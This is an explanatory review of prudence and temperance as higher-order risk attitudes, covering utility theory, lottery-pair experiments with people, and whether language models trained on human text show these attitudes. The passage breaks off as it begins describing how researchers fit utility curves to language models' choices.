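# Whether language models reproduce human patterns of prudence and temperance

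## What prudence and temperance are and how a choice reveals them

Prudence and temperance are among what economists call higher-order risk attitudes, which are distinct from ordinary risk aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. A prudent person who has to bear a risk with an average payoff of zero prefers to bear it when they are better off. A temperate person who has to bear two independent risks of that kind prefers to keep them apart.

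Both words have a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. The economist Miles Kimball gave "prudence" its technical sense. *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1989) describes it as a readiness to "prepare and forearm oneself", whereas risk aversion is how much one dislikes uncertainty and would avoid it if one could. A household that saves more because next year's income has become less certain is prudent in this sense. Kimball also coined "temperance", which leads someone facing one unavoidable risk to reduce their exposure to another (Deck and Schlesinger, 2009, *Exploring Higher-Order Risk Effects*). Adults and adolescents are on average both prudent and temperate, according to *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026), though experimental results on temperance are mixed.

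Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from human writing and from human judgements of their answers, so they might have picked up prudence and temperance. No published study appears to have given them the standard tests for these attitudes. The existing evidence concerns their risk aversion, financial advice and conduct in longer tasks, and most of it bears only indirectly on prudence and temperance. Judging its relevance requires definitions exact enough to tell the attitudes apart.

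### Expected utility and its derivatives

Expected utility theory, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, supposes that a chooser assigns a number $u(x)$, the utility, to each final amount of money $x$ and picks the gamble with the highest average utility. If $u$ is a straight line, the chooser is an expected-value maximiser, who compares only average payoffs and has no risk attitude of any order. If $u$ bends downwards, so that its second derivative $u''$ is negative, each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before it. The possible losses in a fair gamble then lower average utility by more than the possible gains raise it.

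For example, suppose a chooser has logarithmic utility, $u(x) = \ln x$. A coin flip between 130 and 70 pays 100 on average, but this chooser finds it only as good as a sure 95.4. That sure amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent, and the 4.6 difference from the average is its risk premium.

The third and fourth derivatives describe how the harm from a risk changes with wealth. Write $\varepsilon$ for a risk with an average of zero, and let

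$$w(x) = E\,u(x+\varepsilon) - u(x)$$

be the change in average utility when someone with wealth $x$ takes on $\varepsilon$. (The $E$ stands for an average over the possible outcomes.) Economists call $w$ the utility premium. For a small risk with variance $\sigma^2$ it is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 u''(x)$, so each further derivative of $u$ has a plain reading:

- $u'' < 0$ makes $w$ negative. The risk hurts.
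- $u''' > 0$ makes $w$ rise with wealth. The same risk hurts less when one is richer.
- $u'''' < 0$ makes $w$ concave. Extra wealth still softens the blow for a prudent person, but by less and less.

The approximation is only for intuition. The same results hold for risks of any size by Jensen's inequality, the rule that the average of a concave function's values is at most the function's value at the average.

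### A choice that reveals prudence

Economists long defined prudence either by the sign of $u'''$ or by the saving behaviour that follows from it. Both definitions depend on a model of the chooser. In *Putting Risk in Its Proper Place*, Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2006) instead defined prudence as a preference between two simple lotteries, which requires no utility function. This definition is useful for studying language models because there is no strong reason to assume in advance that a model's answers come from a utility function.

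The definition of prudence starts with two things most people would rather avoid, a sure loss $k$ and a risk $\varepsilon$ that averages zero. A fair coin determines which of two states occurs. One lottery puts the loss in one state and the risk in the other. The alternative puts both in the same state and neither in the other. A prudent chooser prefers the lottery that separates them, whatever the starting wealth, the size of the loss and the shape of the risk. Two lotteries built this way form a risk apportionment pair.

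Suppose someone has 100. If the coin lands heads they lose 40, and if it lands tails they lose nothing. They must also take a fair gamble of plus or minus 30, and they may choose the side of the coin to which it belongs. If they put it on tails, they face the prudent lottery:

- 60 with probability 1/2, 130 with probability 1/4, 70 with probability 1/4.

If they put it on heads, they face the imprudent one:

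- 100 with probability 1/2, 90 with probability 1/4, 30 with probability 1/4.

Each lottery pays 80 on average and has a variance of 850, and the two are mirror images of each other around 80. They differ in the direction of their long tails. The third central moment, the average cubed deviation from the mean, is +27,000 for the prudent lottery and −27,000 for the imprudent one.

An expected-value maximiser is therefore indifferent between the two lotteries. Risk aversion does not determine the choice either, because neither lottery is a more spread-out version of the other. Deck and Schlesinger stress that both facts make such pairs useful to an experimenter, because a consistent preference has to come from something beyond second-order risk preferences.

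The link to $u'''$ takes one rearrangement. With starting wealth $x$, choosing the prudent lottery means that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(x-k) + \tfrac{1}{2}E\,u(x+\varepsilon) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}u(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}E\,u(x-k+\varepsilon),$$

and moving the terms around gives $w(x) \geq w(x-k)$. The risk must do less damage at the higher wealth. For this to hold at every wealth and for every loss, $w$ must never fall as wealth rises, which is the condition $u''' \geq 0$. Under log utility the gamble of plus or minus 30 costs 0.047 units of utility at a wealth of 100 and 0.144 units at 60, about three times as much. The certainty equivalents come out at about 75.7 for the prudent lottery and 72.1 for the imprudent one. A chooser with log utility would give up some 3.6 of a sure amount to have the risk on the right side of the coin, and extra money attached to the imprudent lottery would measure how strong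 the preference is.

The definition of prudence covers all losses, all risks and all levels of wealth, so a single prudent choice is consistent with prudence but doesn't prove it, though a single firm choice of the imprudent lottery refutes it. Experimenters therefore vary the amounts and count the prudent choices.

The way the lotteries are presented can also affect the choice. The story of the coin and the second gamble is the compound form, and the two lists of outcomes are the reduced form. The two forms are equivalent under expected utility, but a person may well see the reason for separating two harms in the compound form and miss it in a list of six numbers. The same could be true of a language model.

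### A choice that reveals temperance

For temperance, Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger replace the sure loss with a second zero-average risk, independent of the first. A temperate chooser prefers facing one risk on heads and the other on tails to facing both on one side of the coin and neither on the other.

Take a wealth of 100 again, and two independent gambles of plus or minus 30. With one gamble on each side of the coin, the outcome is 130 or 70, each with probability 1/2. With both on the same side, the chooser keeps 100 if the coin lands on the empty side. If it lands on the loaded side, both gambles win a quarter of the time, both lose a quarter of the time, and they cancel out in the remaining half. Altogether the intemperate lottery pays:

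- 160 with probability 1/8, 100 with probability 3/4, 40 with probability 1/8.

This time the two lotteries have the same average, variance (900) and skewness (zero). They differ in kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the squared variance, which is 1 for the temperate lottery and 4 for the intemperate one. The intemperate lottery has higher kurtosis because it usually has no effect but occasionally has a large one.

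Under log utility, a gamble of plus or minus 30 lowers expected utility by 0.047 when it comes alone and by 0.064 when the other gamble is already there. A negative fourth derivative means that two independent risks aggravate each other in this way. Temperance requires that $E\,w(x+\varepsilon_2) \leq w(x)$, where $w$ is the utility premium of the first risk and $\varepsilon_2$ is the second risk. The inequality holds for all risks and all levels of wealth exactly when $w$ is concave, or equivalently when $u'''' \leq 0$.

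However, the amounts at stake are small. The log-utility certainty equivalents are about 95.4 and 94.6, a gap of 0.8, compared with 3.6 for the prudence pair. Someone with ordinary temperate preferences loses little by picking the other lottery, so inattention or an accident of phrasing can easily outweigh that preference. The intemperate lottery can also attract people because it leaves wealth at exactly 100 three times out of four. For pairs in which one risk is very large and the other very small, Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger note that behavioural researchers might predict an intemperate choice from many people, who would be drawn to the certainty of the state with no risk. An intemperate answer could then reflect a liking for outcomes in which nothing happens more than any view about how risks combine.

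Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger define an attitude for every order $n$ by nesting such pairs inside one another. They prove that under expected utility, this attitude corresponds to the $n$th derivative of the utility function being positive for odd $n$ and negative for even $n$. The fifth-order attitude is called edginess.

### What the usual utility functions decide in advance

In much of applied economics, researchers never ask whether people are prudent or temperate, because the utility function they choose already determines this. The table gives the consequences for the two most common families of utility function, two simpler functions, and a cubic that is useful as a counterexample.

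| Utility function | Risk aversion | Prudence | Temperance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $u = x$ | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Quadratic, $u = x - bx^2$ with $b > 0$ | Yes | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, $u = -e^{-ax}$ with $a > 0$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant relative risk aversion, $u' = x^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma > 0$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cubic, $u = -(200-x)^3$ below 200 | Yes | Yes | Indifferent |

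Quadratic utility depends only on the mean and variance, so it yields a tie in both worked pairs. Kimball notes that, similarly, adding a zero-average risk to future income does not change saving under quadratic utility.

Constant absolute risk aversion means that the chooser would pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble at any wealth. Constant relative risk aversion means that they would pay the same share of their wealth to avoid a gamble that puts a given share of it at risk. Log utility is the case $\gamma = 1$. Differentiating $u' = x^{-\gamma}$ repeatedly gives

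$$u'' = -\gamma x^{-\gamma-1}, \quad u''' = \gamma(\gamma+1)x^{-\gamma-2}, \quad u'''' = -\gamma(\gamma+1)(\gamma+2)x^{-\gamma-3},$$

and the signs alternate for every positive $\gamma$. One number thus fixes all the attitudes at once. A researcher who fits $\gamma$ to somebody's choices and gets a positive value has learned something about risk aversion. The prudence and the temperance came with the formula, and the data had no chance to contradict them. Conversely, a chooser who reliably picks the intemperate lottery cannot have either kind of utility with a positive coefficient, an implication that Deck and Schlesinger draw explicitly.

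The strength of a preference matters as well as its direction. A chooser with $\gamma = 0.1$ is close to risk neutral, and its certainty equivalents for the two lotteries in the prudence pair differ by only about 0.2. Such a chooser is formally prudent, but an experimenter would have trouble detecting such a weak preference.

There is a route to prudence that does not depend on picking a formula. Absolute risk aversion is the ratio $A = -u''/u'$, which John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow introduced in the 1960s. It sets roughly how much a person would pay to avoid a small risk. Most economists assume that it falls as wealth rises, since richer people put more money into risky investments. Kimball's matching measure of absolute prudence is $P = -u'''/u''$. For a risk-averse chooser who prefers more money to less, differentiating $A$ gives

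$$A' = A\,(A - P).$$

If $A' \leq 0$ and $A > 0$, then $P \geq A > 0$, and since $u'' < 0$ this forces $u''' > 0$.

So decreasing absolute risk aversion implies prudence. Kimball observed that $-u'$ plays the same role in the theory of saving as $u$ does in the theory of risk aversion. The same argument, applied one derivative higher, therefore shows that a prudent chooser whose absolute prudence decreases with wealth must also be temperate.

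Prudence does not imply decreasing absolute risk aversion, as the cubic in the table shows. Someone with that utility function would pay about 8.3 to avoid a gamble of plus or minus 30 at a wealth of 100, but only about 6.2 at a wealth of 60, so their absolute risk aversion increases with wealth. They are still prudent, because the gamble reduces their expected utility more at 60 than at 100. They pay less to avoid it at 60 because money is worth much more to them when they are poorer. Schneider and Sutter write that prudence "implies decreasing risk aversion", which is right if it means that a risk reduces expected utility less at higher wealth, but wrong as a claim about the Arrow–Pratt measure. The difference matters when inferring prudence from how a chooser's bets change with wealth.

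### Why skewness and kurtosis are only rough translations

Writers on finance often gloss prudence as a liking for positive skewness, the long right-hand tail of a lottery ticket, and temperance as a dislike of kurtosis. The gloss comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates average utility by a sum of moments:

$$E\,u(X) \approx u(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}u''(\mu)M_2 + \tfrac{1}{6}u'''(\mu)M_3 + \tfrac{1}{24}u''''(\mu)M_4.$$

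Here $\mu$ is the mean of the gamble $X$ and $M_n$ is its $n$th central moment. The formula leaves out the later terms of the series, which can be large. If they are ignored, a positive third derivative looks like a preference for a larger $M_3$, and a negative fourth derivative looks like an aversion to a larger $M_4$.

Describing prudence as a preference for higher skewness is reasonably accurate within risk apportionment pairs. Ebert and Wiesen (2009), in *An experimental methodology testing for prudence and third-order preferences*, show that the skewness of the prudent lottery exceeds that of the imprudent one by $3kE[\varepsilon^2]/(2\sigma^3)$, which is always positive. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of both lotteries. Ebert (2010), in *Moment characterization of higher-order risk preferences*, extends the result to every odd moment from the third upwards.

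The prudent lottery has higher kurtosis than the imprudent one if the added risk is right-skewed, lower kurtosis if it is left-skewed, and the same kurtosis only if the risk has no skew, as in the worked pair. One of Ebert and Wiesen's pairs uses a loss of 40 and a risk that gains 13.3 nine times in ten and loses 120 otherwise. That risk is left-skewed, so the imprudent lottery has higher kurtosis. A prudent chooser must separate the loss from the risk in all of these cases, but someone who likes skewness and also reacts to kurtosis might not. Ebert and Wiesen conclude that a test using only symmetric risks covers just part of what prudence means.

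Temperance pairs behave similarly. The intemperate lottery always has the larger fourth moment, by three times the product of the two variances, which is 2,430,000 in the worked example. If either risk is skewed, the fifth moments can also differ, in either direction, but a temperate chooser must still keep the risks apart.

A prudent person can prefer the less right-skewed of two lotteries with the same mean and variance if the lotteries weren't built by combining a loss and a risk. Compare a coin flip between 130 and 70 with a gamble that pays 200 with probability 5%, 100 with probability 88.75% and 20 with probability 6.25%. Both have a mean of 100 and a variance of 900, but the coin flip has no skewness, while the gamble is right-skewed, with a third central moment of +18,000. Log utility is prudent at every level of wealth, yet under it the coin flip is worth a certain 95.4 and the gamble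 only 93.6, because the small chance of getting 20 lowers expected utility more than the chance of getting 200 raises it.

The problem is not specific to logarithmic utility. Brockett and Kahane (1992), in *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference*, show that a risk-averse investor with any common utility function may prefer a project with a lower mean, a higher variance and less positive skewness. Brockett and Garven (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Relationship Between Preferences and Moment Orderings*, build similar counterexamples from smooth, single-peaked distributions with equal means, and call the supposed link between a positive third derivative and a preference for skewness "folklore". *Do investors dislike kurtosis?* (2007) raises the same difficulty at the fourth order, because a moment is an average over the whole distribution and gambles of very different shapes can share its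 value. If a language model tends to choose long shots or avoid fat tails, that hints at its higher-order attitudes but does not replace a test using choices between the right pairs of gambles.

### Where a language model could get a risk attitude

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage could pass on human attitudes to risk or wear them away.

A language model begins as a base model, which learns only to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of human writing. The collection includes insurance advice, gamblers' memoirs, proverbs about spreading risk, and economics textbooks whose utility functions imply prudence and temperance. It probably also includes published lottery experiments with their results. To predict such text well, a model has to reproduce a lot of human reasoning about risk. But the authors range from cautious savers to people who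 buy lottery tickets, and a base model continues in whatever style the prompt establishes, so it may have no single attitude toward risk. People also rarely write down which outcome of a coin flip they would rather have an extra risk attached to, so the training text may reflect what they say about risk better than how they choose.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. This could make the model more or less prudent and temperate. An example response about household finances is likely to recommend an emergency fund and a spread of investments, as a prudent and temperate person would. An example response to a textbook question about a gamble is likely to calculate only the average payoff, which is the same for both options in each of the worked pairs.

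In training on human feedback, people compare alternative answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind they prefer, usually using a second model that predicts the ratings. Raters who favour careful, hedged answers would push the model towards caution. Few raters are likely to have compared answers about a risk apportionment pair, though, so any prudence or temperance the model acquired at this stage would be a by-product of general caution. General caution is closer to risk aversion, and a chooser with a quadratic utility function can be very risk-averse without being prudent or temperate.

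Reasoning models go through a further stage of training in which they practise working through problems at length, often in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answers and reward the correct ones. This may strengthen the habit of reducing every gamble to its average payoff. Training maximises the model's average reward, but this doesn't mean the model must become an expected-value maximiser, because the reward is a score that developers assign during training and is separate from the money in a user's question. A model could earn a perfect score on its mathematics and still answer questions about its own choices as a person with log utility would.

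If training did produce an expected-value maximiser, it would be indifferent between the lotteries in each of the two pairs, but its answers could still show a pattern. If it habitually picked the first option, for example, it would look perfectly prudent in an experiment that always listed the prudent lottery first.

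## How people choose in prudence and temperance experiments

People choose the prudent lottery in a clear majority of experimental trials. They choose the temperate lottery less often, and in one early experiment they mostly avoided it. A language model with human risk attitudes would have to reproduce both these averages and the large differences between individuals.

### Early experiments and their disagreement over temperance

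Deck and Schlesinger, who knew of no earlier experiment on temperance, gave ten tasks to 99 business students in Alabama and Arkansas. Each task involved a sum of money and a coin flip. In one of the six prudence tasks, a student started with $10.50, chose which side of the coin would add $9, and then chose whether to put a gamble of plus or minus $1 on the same side or the other side. The same side is the prudent choice, because the student then faces the gamble when richer. The four temperance tasks replaced the $9 with a second gamble. A die roll determined which task was paid, and students earned between $5 and $105.

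The students made the prudent choice 61% of the time and the temperate choice 38% of the time. Half of them combined the two gambles in at least three of the four temperance tasks.

Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2011), in *Higher Order Risk Attitudes, Demographics, and Financial Decisions*, studied a far larger group and got a different result on temperance. Their participants were 3,457 members of a Dutch internet panel representative of the country's population and 109 students at Tilburg University. Each made 17 choices, including five that tested prudence and five that tested temperance. The screen showed each lottery as coloured dice. A red die determined the basic prize, and white and black dice added the gambles. In one temperance task, participants had €90 and two gambles of plus or minus €30, and chose whether the gambles would apply on the same rolls of the red die or on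 different ones.

| Participants | Prudent choices | Temperate choices |
|---|---|---|
| US business students (Deck and Schlesinger) | 61% | 38% |
| Dutch panel (Noussair and colleagues) | 67–70%, depending on the task | 59–62%, depending on the task |
| Dutch students (Noussair and colleagues) | 87–92%, depending on the task | 53–70%, depending on the task |

The Dutch averages combine people who chose very differently. For each attitude, the most common result was to make all five choices in line with it, yet a considerable fraction of participants chose the intemperate lottery all five times. An average of 60% temperate choices therefore doesn't describe a typical person who leans slightly towards temperance. A language model that picked the temperate lottery at random 60% of the time would match the average but behave like few of the participants.

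Deck and Schlesinger suspected that their students were gambling with the experimenters' money and trying for the highest payoff. That could explain intemperance, since the largest prize can be won only when the two gambles are combined. But the Dutch participants could not lose their own money either, and most of their choices were temperate. Being a student doesn't explain the difference, because the Tilburg students were about as temperate as the panel. The procedures differed in many small ways, and nobody has isolated the one responsible.

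Most other experiments agree with the Dutch result. *Consistency of Higher Order Risk Preferences* (Deck and Schlesinger, 2012) lists only one experiment until then in which intemperance was more common than temperance, an earlier one by Deck and Schlesinger themselves. *On the Robustness of Higher Order Risk Preferences* (Deck and Schlesinger, 2018) describes the usual finding as risk aversion, prudence and "to a lesser degree" temperance. Schneider and Sutter report the same overall pattern for adults, citing a review of the experiments, *Higher order risk attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2018).

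Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, predicts the intemperate result. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give extreme outcomes too much weight. Deck and Schlesinger apply it to the task with $10.50, an extra $9 and a gamble of plus or minus $1, taking the average payoff of $15 as the reference point. If the gamble goes on the poorer side of the coin, losing it produces the worst possible outcome, which gets extra weight, so the fair gamble feels like an average loss of 34 cents. On the richer side, winning it produces the best possible outcome, so the gamble feels like an average gain of 42 cents.

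So the person puts the gamble on the richer side, as a prudent person would, but does so because they distort probabilities. With parameters close to Tversky and Kahneman's, the theory predicts the prudent lottery in all six prudence tasks and the intemperate one in all four temperance tasks. A majority of the students chose the predicted lottery in every task of the original experiment. Their choices in the prudence tasks still count as prudent, but they are weak evidence that $u'''$ is positive.

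### Why people who like risk can also be prudent

Some of the disagreement about temperance may reflect a mixture of two types of people. Some prefer to combine good with bad, so that they get some of each whatever happens. Others prefer to combine good with good, even though this also puts the bad things together. Deck and Schlesinger develop this idea in their 2012 paper, building on theoretical work by David Crainich, Louis Eeckhoudt and Alain Trannoy.

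Risk-averse people who combine good with bad and risk lovers who combine good with good both make the prudent choice. In the prudence pair from the previous section, wealth is 100, the loss is 40 and the gamble is plus or minus 30. Both groups regard the loss as bad. Risk-averse people also regard the gamble as bad, so they put it in the state without the loss to keep the two apart. Risk lovers regard the gamble as good, so they put it in the same state to combine it with the better outcome, which gives the same lottery.

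A temperance pair involves two gambles. Risk-averse people see both gambles as bad and separate them, while risk lovers see both as good and combine them. The two types therefore choose differently on temperance, though they choose alike on prudence. At higher orders, they continue to agree on the odd ones and disagree on the even ones.

The utility function $u(x) = e^{x/100}$ is an example of the second type, since all its derivatives are positive. In the worked prudence pair, a chooser with this function values the prudent lottery at 84.7 and the imprudent one at 83.8. Both values exceed the average payoff of 80 because the chooser enjoys risk. In the temperance pair, the chooser slightly prefers the intemperate lottery, valuing it at 104.5 and the temperate one at 104.4.

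Much simpler rules that ignore probabilities produce the same two patterns. The prudent lottery in the worked pair has both the higher maximum (130 against 100) and the higher minimum (60 against 30), so someone who looks only at the best outcome and someone who looks only at the worst will both choose it. In the temperance pair, the intemperate lottery has the higher maximum (160 against 130) and the temperate lottery has the higher minimum (70 against 40), so the first person will choose the intemperate lottery and the second will choose the temperate one.

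But liking risk does not by itself imply prudence or intemperance, a point Deck and Schlesinger credit to Sebastian Ebert. For example, someone with utility $u(x) = x^{1.5}$ likes risk because $u''$ is positive, but chooses the imprudent lottery because $u'''$ is negative. Whether actual risk lovers combine good with good is an empirical question.

Deck and Schlesinger asked participants to choose one lottery from each of 38 pairs, covering the first six orders of risk attitude. They report a fair amount of support for two types of people, risk-averse participants who generally combined good outcomes with bad ones and risk lovers who generally combined good with good. The support was weak at the fifth order, and choices at the sixth were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, which Deck and Schlesinger attribute to the growing complexity of the lotteries.

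The Dutch data fit the theory less well. Noussair and colleagues offered each participant five choices between a sure amount and an even chance of €65 or €5. The 317 people who never took the sure amount, even when it was €40 against an average payoff of €35, averaged 2.27 prudent choices out of five and 1.73 temperate ones. The 1,409 people who always took it averaged 3.87 and 3.57. The most risk-seeking group was intemperate, as the theory predicts, but also slightly imprudent. The two groups differed only a little more in temperance than in prudence.

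An average of 2.27 is close to the 2.5 expected from random choice, and the group could be a mix of some consistent risk lovers and people who were confused or inattentive. It could also include people with preferences like $x^{1.5}$. Either way, a prudent choice is weak evidence of whether the chooser likes risk, and a temperate choice is somewhat stronger evidence.

### Measuring how strong the attitudes are

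Experiments usually measure the strength of a person's prudence or temperance by counting their prudent or temperate choices. This count is crude because a person who always slightly prefers the prudent lottery gets the same score as one who would pay a lot for it.

Noussair and colleagues added two choices that directly test the strength of people's preferences. In the first, participants chose between an even chance of €40 or €30 and an even chance of €50 or €24, so the safer lottery had a lower average. The second was a prudence pair in which the prudent option had the larger gamble. Both options gave an even chance of €30 or €50. The prudent option added a gamble of plus or minus €25 to the €50 outcome, and the other option added a gamble of plus or minus €15 to the €30 outcome.

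Under constant relative risk aversion, anyone with a coefficient $\gamma$ above 1 must choose the safer lottery in the first choice and the prudent lottery in the second. Anyone with a coefficient between 0 and 1 must reject both, and anyone with a coefficient of 1, which is log utility, is indifferent in both choices. The two choices should therefore agree for every risk-averse person with this kind of utility, apart from mistakes and ties.

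In the Dutch panel, 51% chose the safer lottery and 61% the prudent one. Among the students, 37% chose the safer lottery and 83% the prudent one, so at least 46% chose the prudent lottery but not the safer one. Constant relative risk aversion allows that combination only for risk lovers, whose coefficient is negative. Few students can have been risk lovers, because 92% of them took a sure €35 over a coin flip with the same average payoff. People can therefore be more prudent than a single fitted coefficient of risk aversion would imply.

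Schneider and Sutter developed a way to estimate the strength of all three attitudes from choices between a sure amount and a coin flip. In 2018, they tested 658 pupils, nearly all aged 10 to 18, at four German schools. Each pupil first chose between 70 units of experimental money for sure and a coin flip for 140 or nothing. The computer lowered the sure amount for the next choice if the pupil took it, and raised it if the pupil chose the coin flip. After three choices, the midpoint of the remaining range served as the certainty equivalent.

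Such answers can be turned into a utility curve that assigns 0 a utility of 0 and 140 a utility of 1. If a pupil is indifferent between the first coin flip and a sure 60, 60 has a utility of 0.5. A coin flip between 0 and 60 then identifies the amount with a utility of 0.25, and one between 60 and 140 identifies the amount with a utility of 0.75. The computer chose three more coin flips to fill the widest gaps. With the two endpoints, this gave eight points on each pupil's curve after 18 choices, which took about two minutes.

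Schneider and Sutter fitted a flexible curve through the points, with a penalty for bends. For each pupil they repeatedly left out two points and chose the penalty that best predicted them from the rest. Inconsistent answers lead to a smoother curve, so the method does not mistake noise for a strong attitude. They then averaged each derivative along the curve and calculated

$$r = -\frac{u''}{u'}, \qquad p = \frac{u'''}{u'}, \qquad t = -\frac{u''''}{u'}$$

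for risk aversion, prudence and temperance. Kimball's measure of prudence, $-u'''/u''$, has $u''$ in the denominator and would be negative for a prudent risk lover. Dividing by $u'$ avoids this.

By these measures, 70% of the pupils were risk averse, 67% were prudent and 57% were temperate. The median for temperance was 0.02 standard deviations above zero, so a large share of pupils were close to neutral. The proportions depend on the formula, and 88% of the same pupils were prudent under a simpler calculation from the first three certainty equivalents.

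In the German experiment, risk aversion correlated at 0.87 with temperance and 0.56 with prudence. This fits the theory of two types, in which temperance accompanies risk aversion but prudence need not. The corresponding correlations in the Dutch experiment were much lower, at 0.32 and 0.25. Part of the difference may come from the German method, which derives all three measures from one fitted curve and assumes expected utility.

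The temperance estimate is the most sensitive to error because it requires a fourth derivative from eight points. Schneider and Sutter report that it was robust to added artificial noise, and that their results held in checks for probability weighting and reference points. They also gave the pupils three ordinary prudence pairs, and those who chose more prudent lotteries tended to have higher values of $p$. This is some evidence that the two methods measure the same thing.

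Personal characteristics explain little of the variation in any of the attitudes. Women and girls were more risk averse and more temperate than men and boys in both countries. In Germany, girls were also more prudent than boys, but the Dutch experiment found no such difference. Tilburg students who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking were more prudent. In the German schools, pupils with higher cognitive ability were less risk averse and less temperate, but not clearly more or less prudent.

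### From laboratory choices to everyday behaviour

If lottery choices reflect people's attitudes to risk outside the experiment, they should predict how people save, invest and look after themselves. In the Dutch panel, they did so modestly. Noussair and colleagues found that prudent people were more likely to have a savings account and less likely to have credit card debt. Each additional prudent choice out of five was associated with 11% to 25% more wealth, depending on the specification, but the relationship weakened after they adjusted for education, income and similar factors. Temperate people were less likely to hold risky investments, especially if their income was uncertain. The 2014 journal version, which has the same title, also links prudence to saving and temperance to less risky portfolios.

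Risk aversion predicted none of these financial outcomes. Higher-order risk attitudes may matter more for household finance, but Noussair and colleagues point out that they measured risk aversion with a different kind of task, and that a measure built like the prudence and temperance tasks might have predicted them better.

Schneider and Sutter studied a wider range of behaviour, all self-reported. Their questionnaire asked pupils about smoking, drinking, weight, exercise, saving, insurance and planning, and whether they felt uneasy when they couldn't use their phones. Pupils whose prudence was one standard deviation higher scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on smartphone addiction and 0.15 lower on addictive behaviour in general. For risk aversion, both associations were close to zero. More temperate pupils made fewer risky investments and planned more cautiously. Both prudence and temperance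 were associated with more saving.

A researcher who had measured only risk aversion in these pupils would have found no link to health or financial behaviour, and would naturally have concluded that attitudes to risk don't matter for either. Schneider and Sutter argue that leaving out other risk preferences helps to explain why laboratory measures of risk aversion so often fail to predict what people do.

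Many studies use a survey question that asks people how willing they are to take risks in general, and treat the answer as a measure of risk aversion. Among the German pupils, the answer also reflected prudence and temperance. When Schneider and Sutter related it to all three attitudes at once, the coefficients were −0.44 for risk aversion, −0.20 for prudence and −0.09 for temperance. After they controlled for prudence and temperance, the survey answer no longer predicted health-related behaviour. The general question therefore cannot be used to measure any one of these attitudes alone.

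Theory predicts that prudent people make less effort to prevent a loss when the effort and the loss fall in the same period, because they would rather keep the money in case the loss occurs. Prudent pupils did report less short-term prevention, such as packing food for a journey. Theory also predicts that prudent people make more effort to prevent distant losses and behave in a less eco-friendly way, but neither relationship appeared. Most of the effects that did appear are small, and all are correlations from a single survey.

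### How presentation changes people's choices

Noussair and colleagues gave some panel members a one-in-ten chance of being paid according to their choices, and gave others the same choices as hypothetical questions. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three attitudes. This makes the human results easier to compare with those from language models, which cannot be paid.

Larger stakes increased risk aversion more than temperance or prudence in the Dutch panel. Another group of the panel faced hypothetical amounts 150 times as large, so that the usual starting sum was about a year's income. The average number of risk-averse choices rose from 3.20 to 3.78 out of five, while temperate choices rose from 2.96 to 3.12 and prudent ones hardly changed. In Deck and Schlesinger's first experiment, though, a fivefold increase in the fixed gain and the gamble raised the share of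 prudent choices from 60% to 71%.

The size of the gambles matters for temperance in particular. When Noussair and colleagues shrank one of the two gambles to a tenth of its size, the average number of temperate choices fell from 3.02 to 2.67, about what random choice would give, as Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger had anticipated. An experiment with one very small gamble could easily make a temperate population look indifferent.

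Deck and Schlesinger also tested whether it matters if the fixed amount is presented as a gain or a loss. They gave 24 additional students a version with a larger starting sum and a possible loss, which kept the final payoffs the same. Prudent choices were more common in two tasks and less common in four, but none of these differences was significant at the 5% level. Temperate choices were less common in all four temperance tasks, dropping from 36% to 13% in one of them, even though these tasks had no fixed amount to reframe. The new version only changed their wording and removed an unnecessary decision about the first gamble. The group was small, but the result suggests that minor changes in procedure can affect temperance.

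Whether to use compound or reduced lotteries is harder to settle. Young people, at least, may have trouble with the reduced form. Schneider and Sutter used a version in which pupils chose between four equally likely payoffs of 50, 50, 80 and 120 and four of 30, 70, 100 and 100. The first list is the prudent choice, but pupils can't see from the payoffs that it keeps a loss and a gamble apart. In an earlier study of Chinese children and adolescents that used similar tasks, choices in one of the three tasks were indistinguishable from random.

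Many people dislike compound lotteries, which unfold in stages, much as they dislike unknown probabilities. Every option in a temperance task combines three lotteries, and Schneider and Sutter warn that people's choices may reflect this dislike as well as temperance. Displaying the two harms may also prompt people to follow a rule of thumb about spreading risks.

### The human benchmark

A language model that chose as people do would show the following pattern:

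- **Prudence is common.** People make the prudent choice about 60% to 70% of the time in most of these groups, and about 90% of the time among the Tilburg students.
- **Temperance is weaker and disputed.** The share is about 60% in the Dutch panel and 38% among the American students.
- **People differ widely.** Many make the same choice every time, including a sizeable minority who are consistently intemperate.
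- **Framing has some effect.** Very small gambles weaken temperance, and changes of wording may do so too, while hypothetical payment makes little difference.

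## Utility curves fitted to language models' choices

Researchers have fitted utility curves to language models' choices between gambles, much as economists do with people's choices. Prudence and temperance correspond to the third and fourth derivatives of utility. In the main studies so far, however, the fitted curves can't be used to test whether a model is prudent or temperate, because the researchers chose formulas that fix those derivatives, or at least their signs, whatever the model chooses.

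### How a model's scores become utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between pairs of annual investment portfolios. The prompt gave only each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, and the model had to reply with just "A" or "B".

Before a language model produces a letter, it computes a score, called a logit, for every item in its vocabulary. The standard sampling rule makes the odds of A against B depend only on the gap between their scores:

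$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \exp\left(\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\tau}\right).$$

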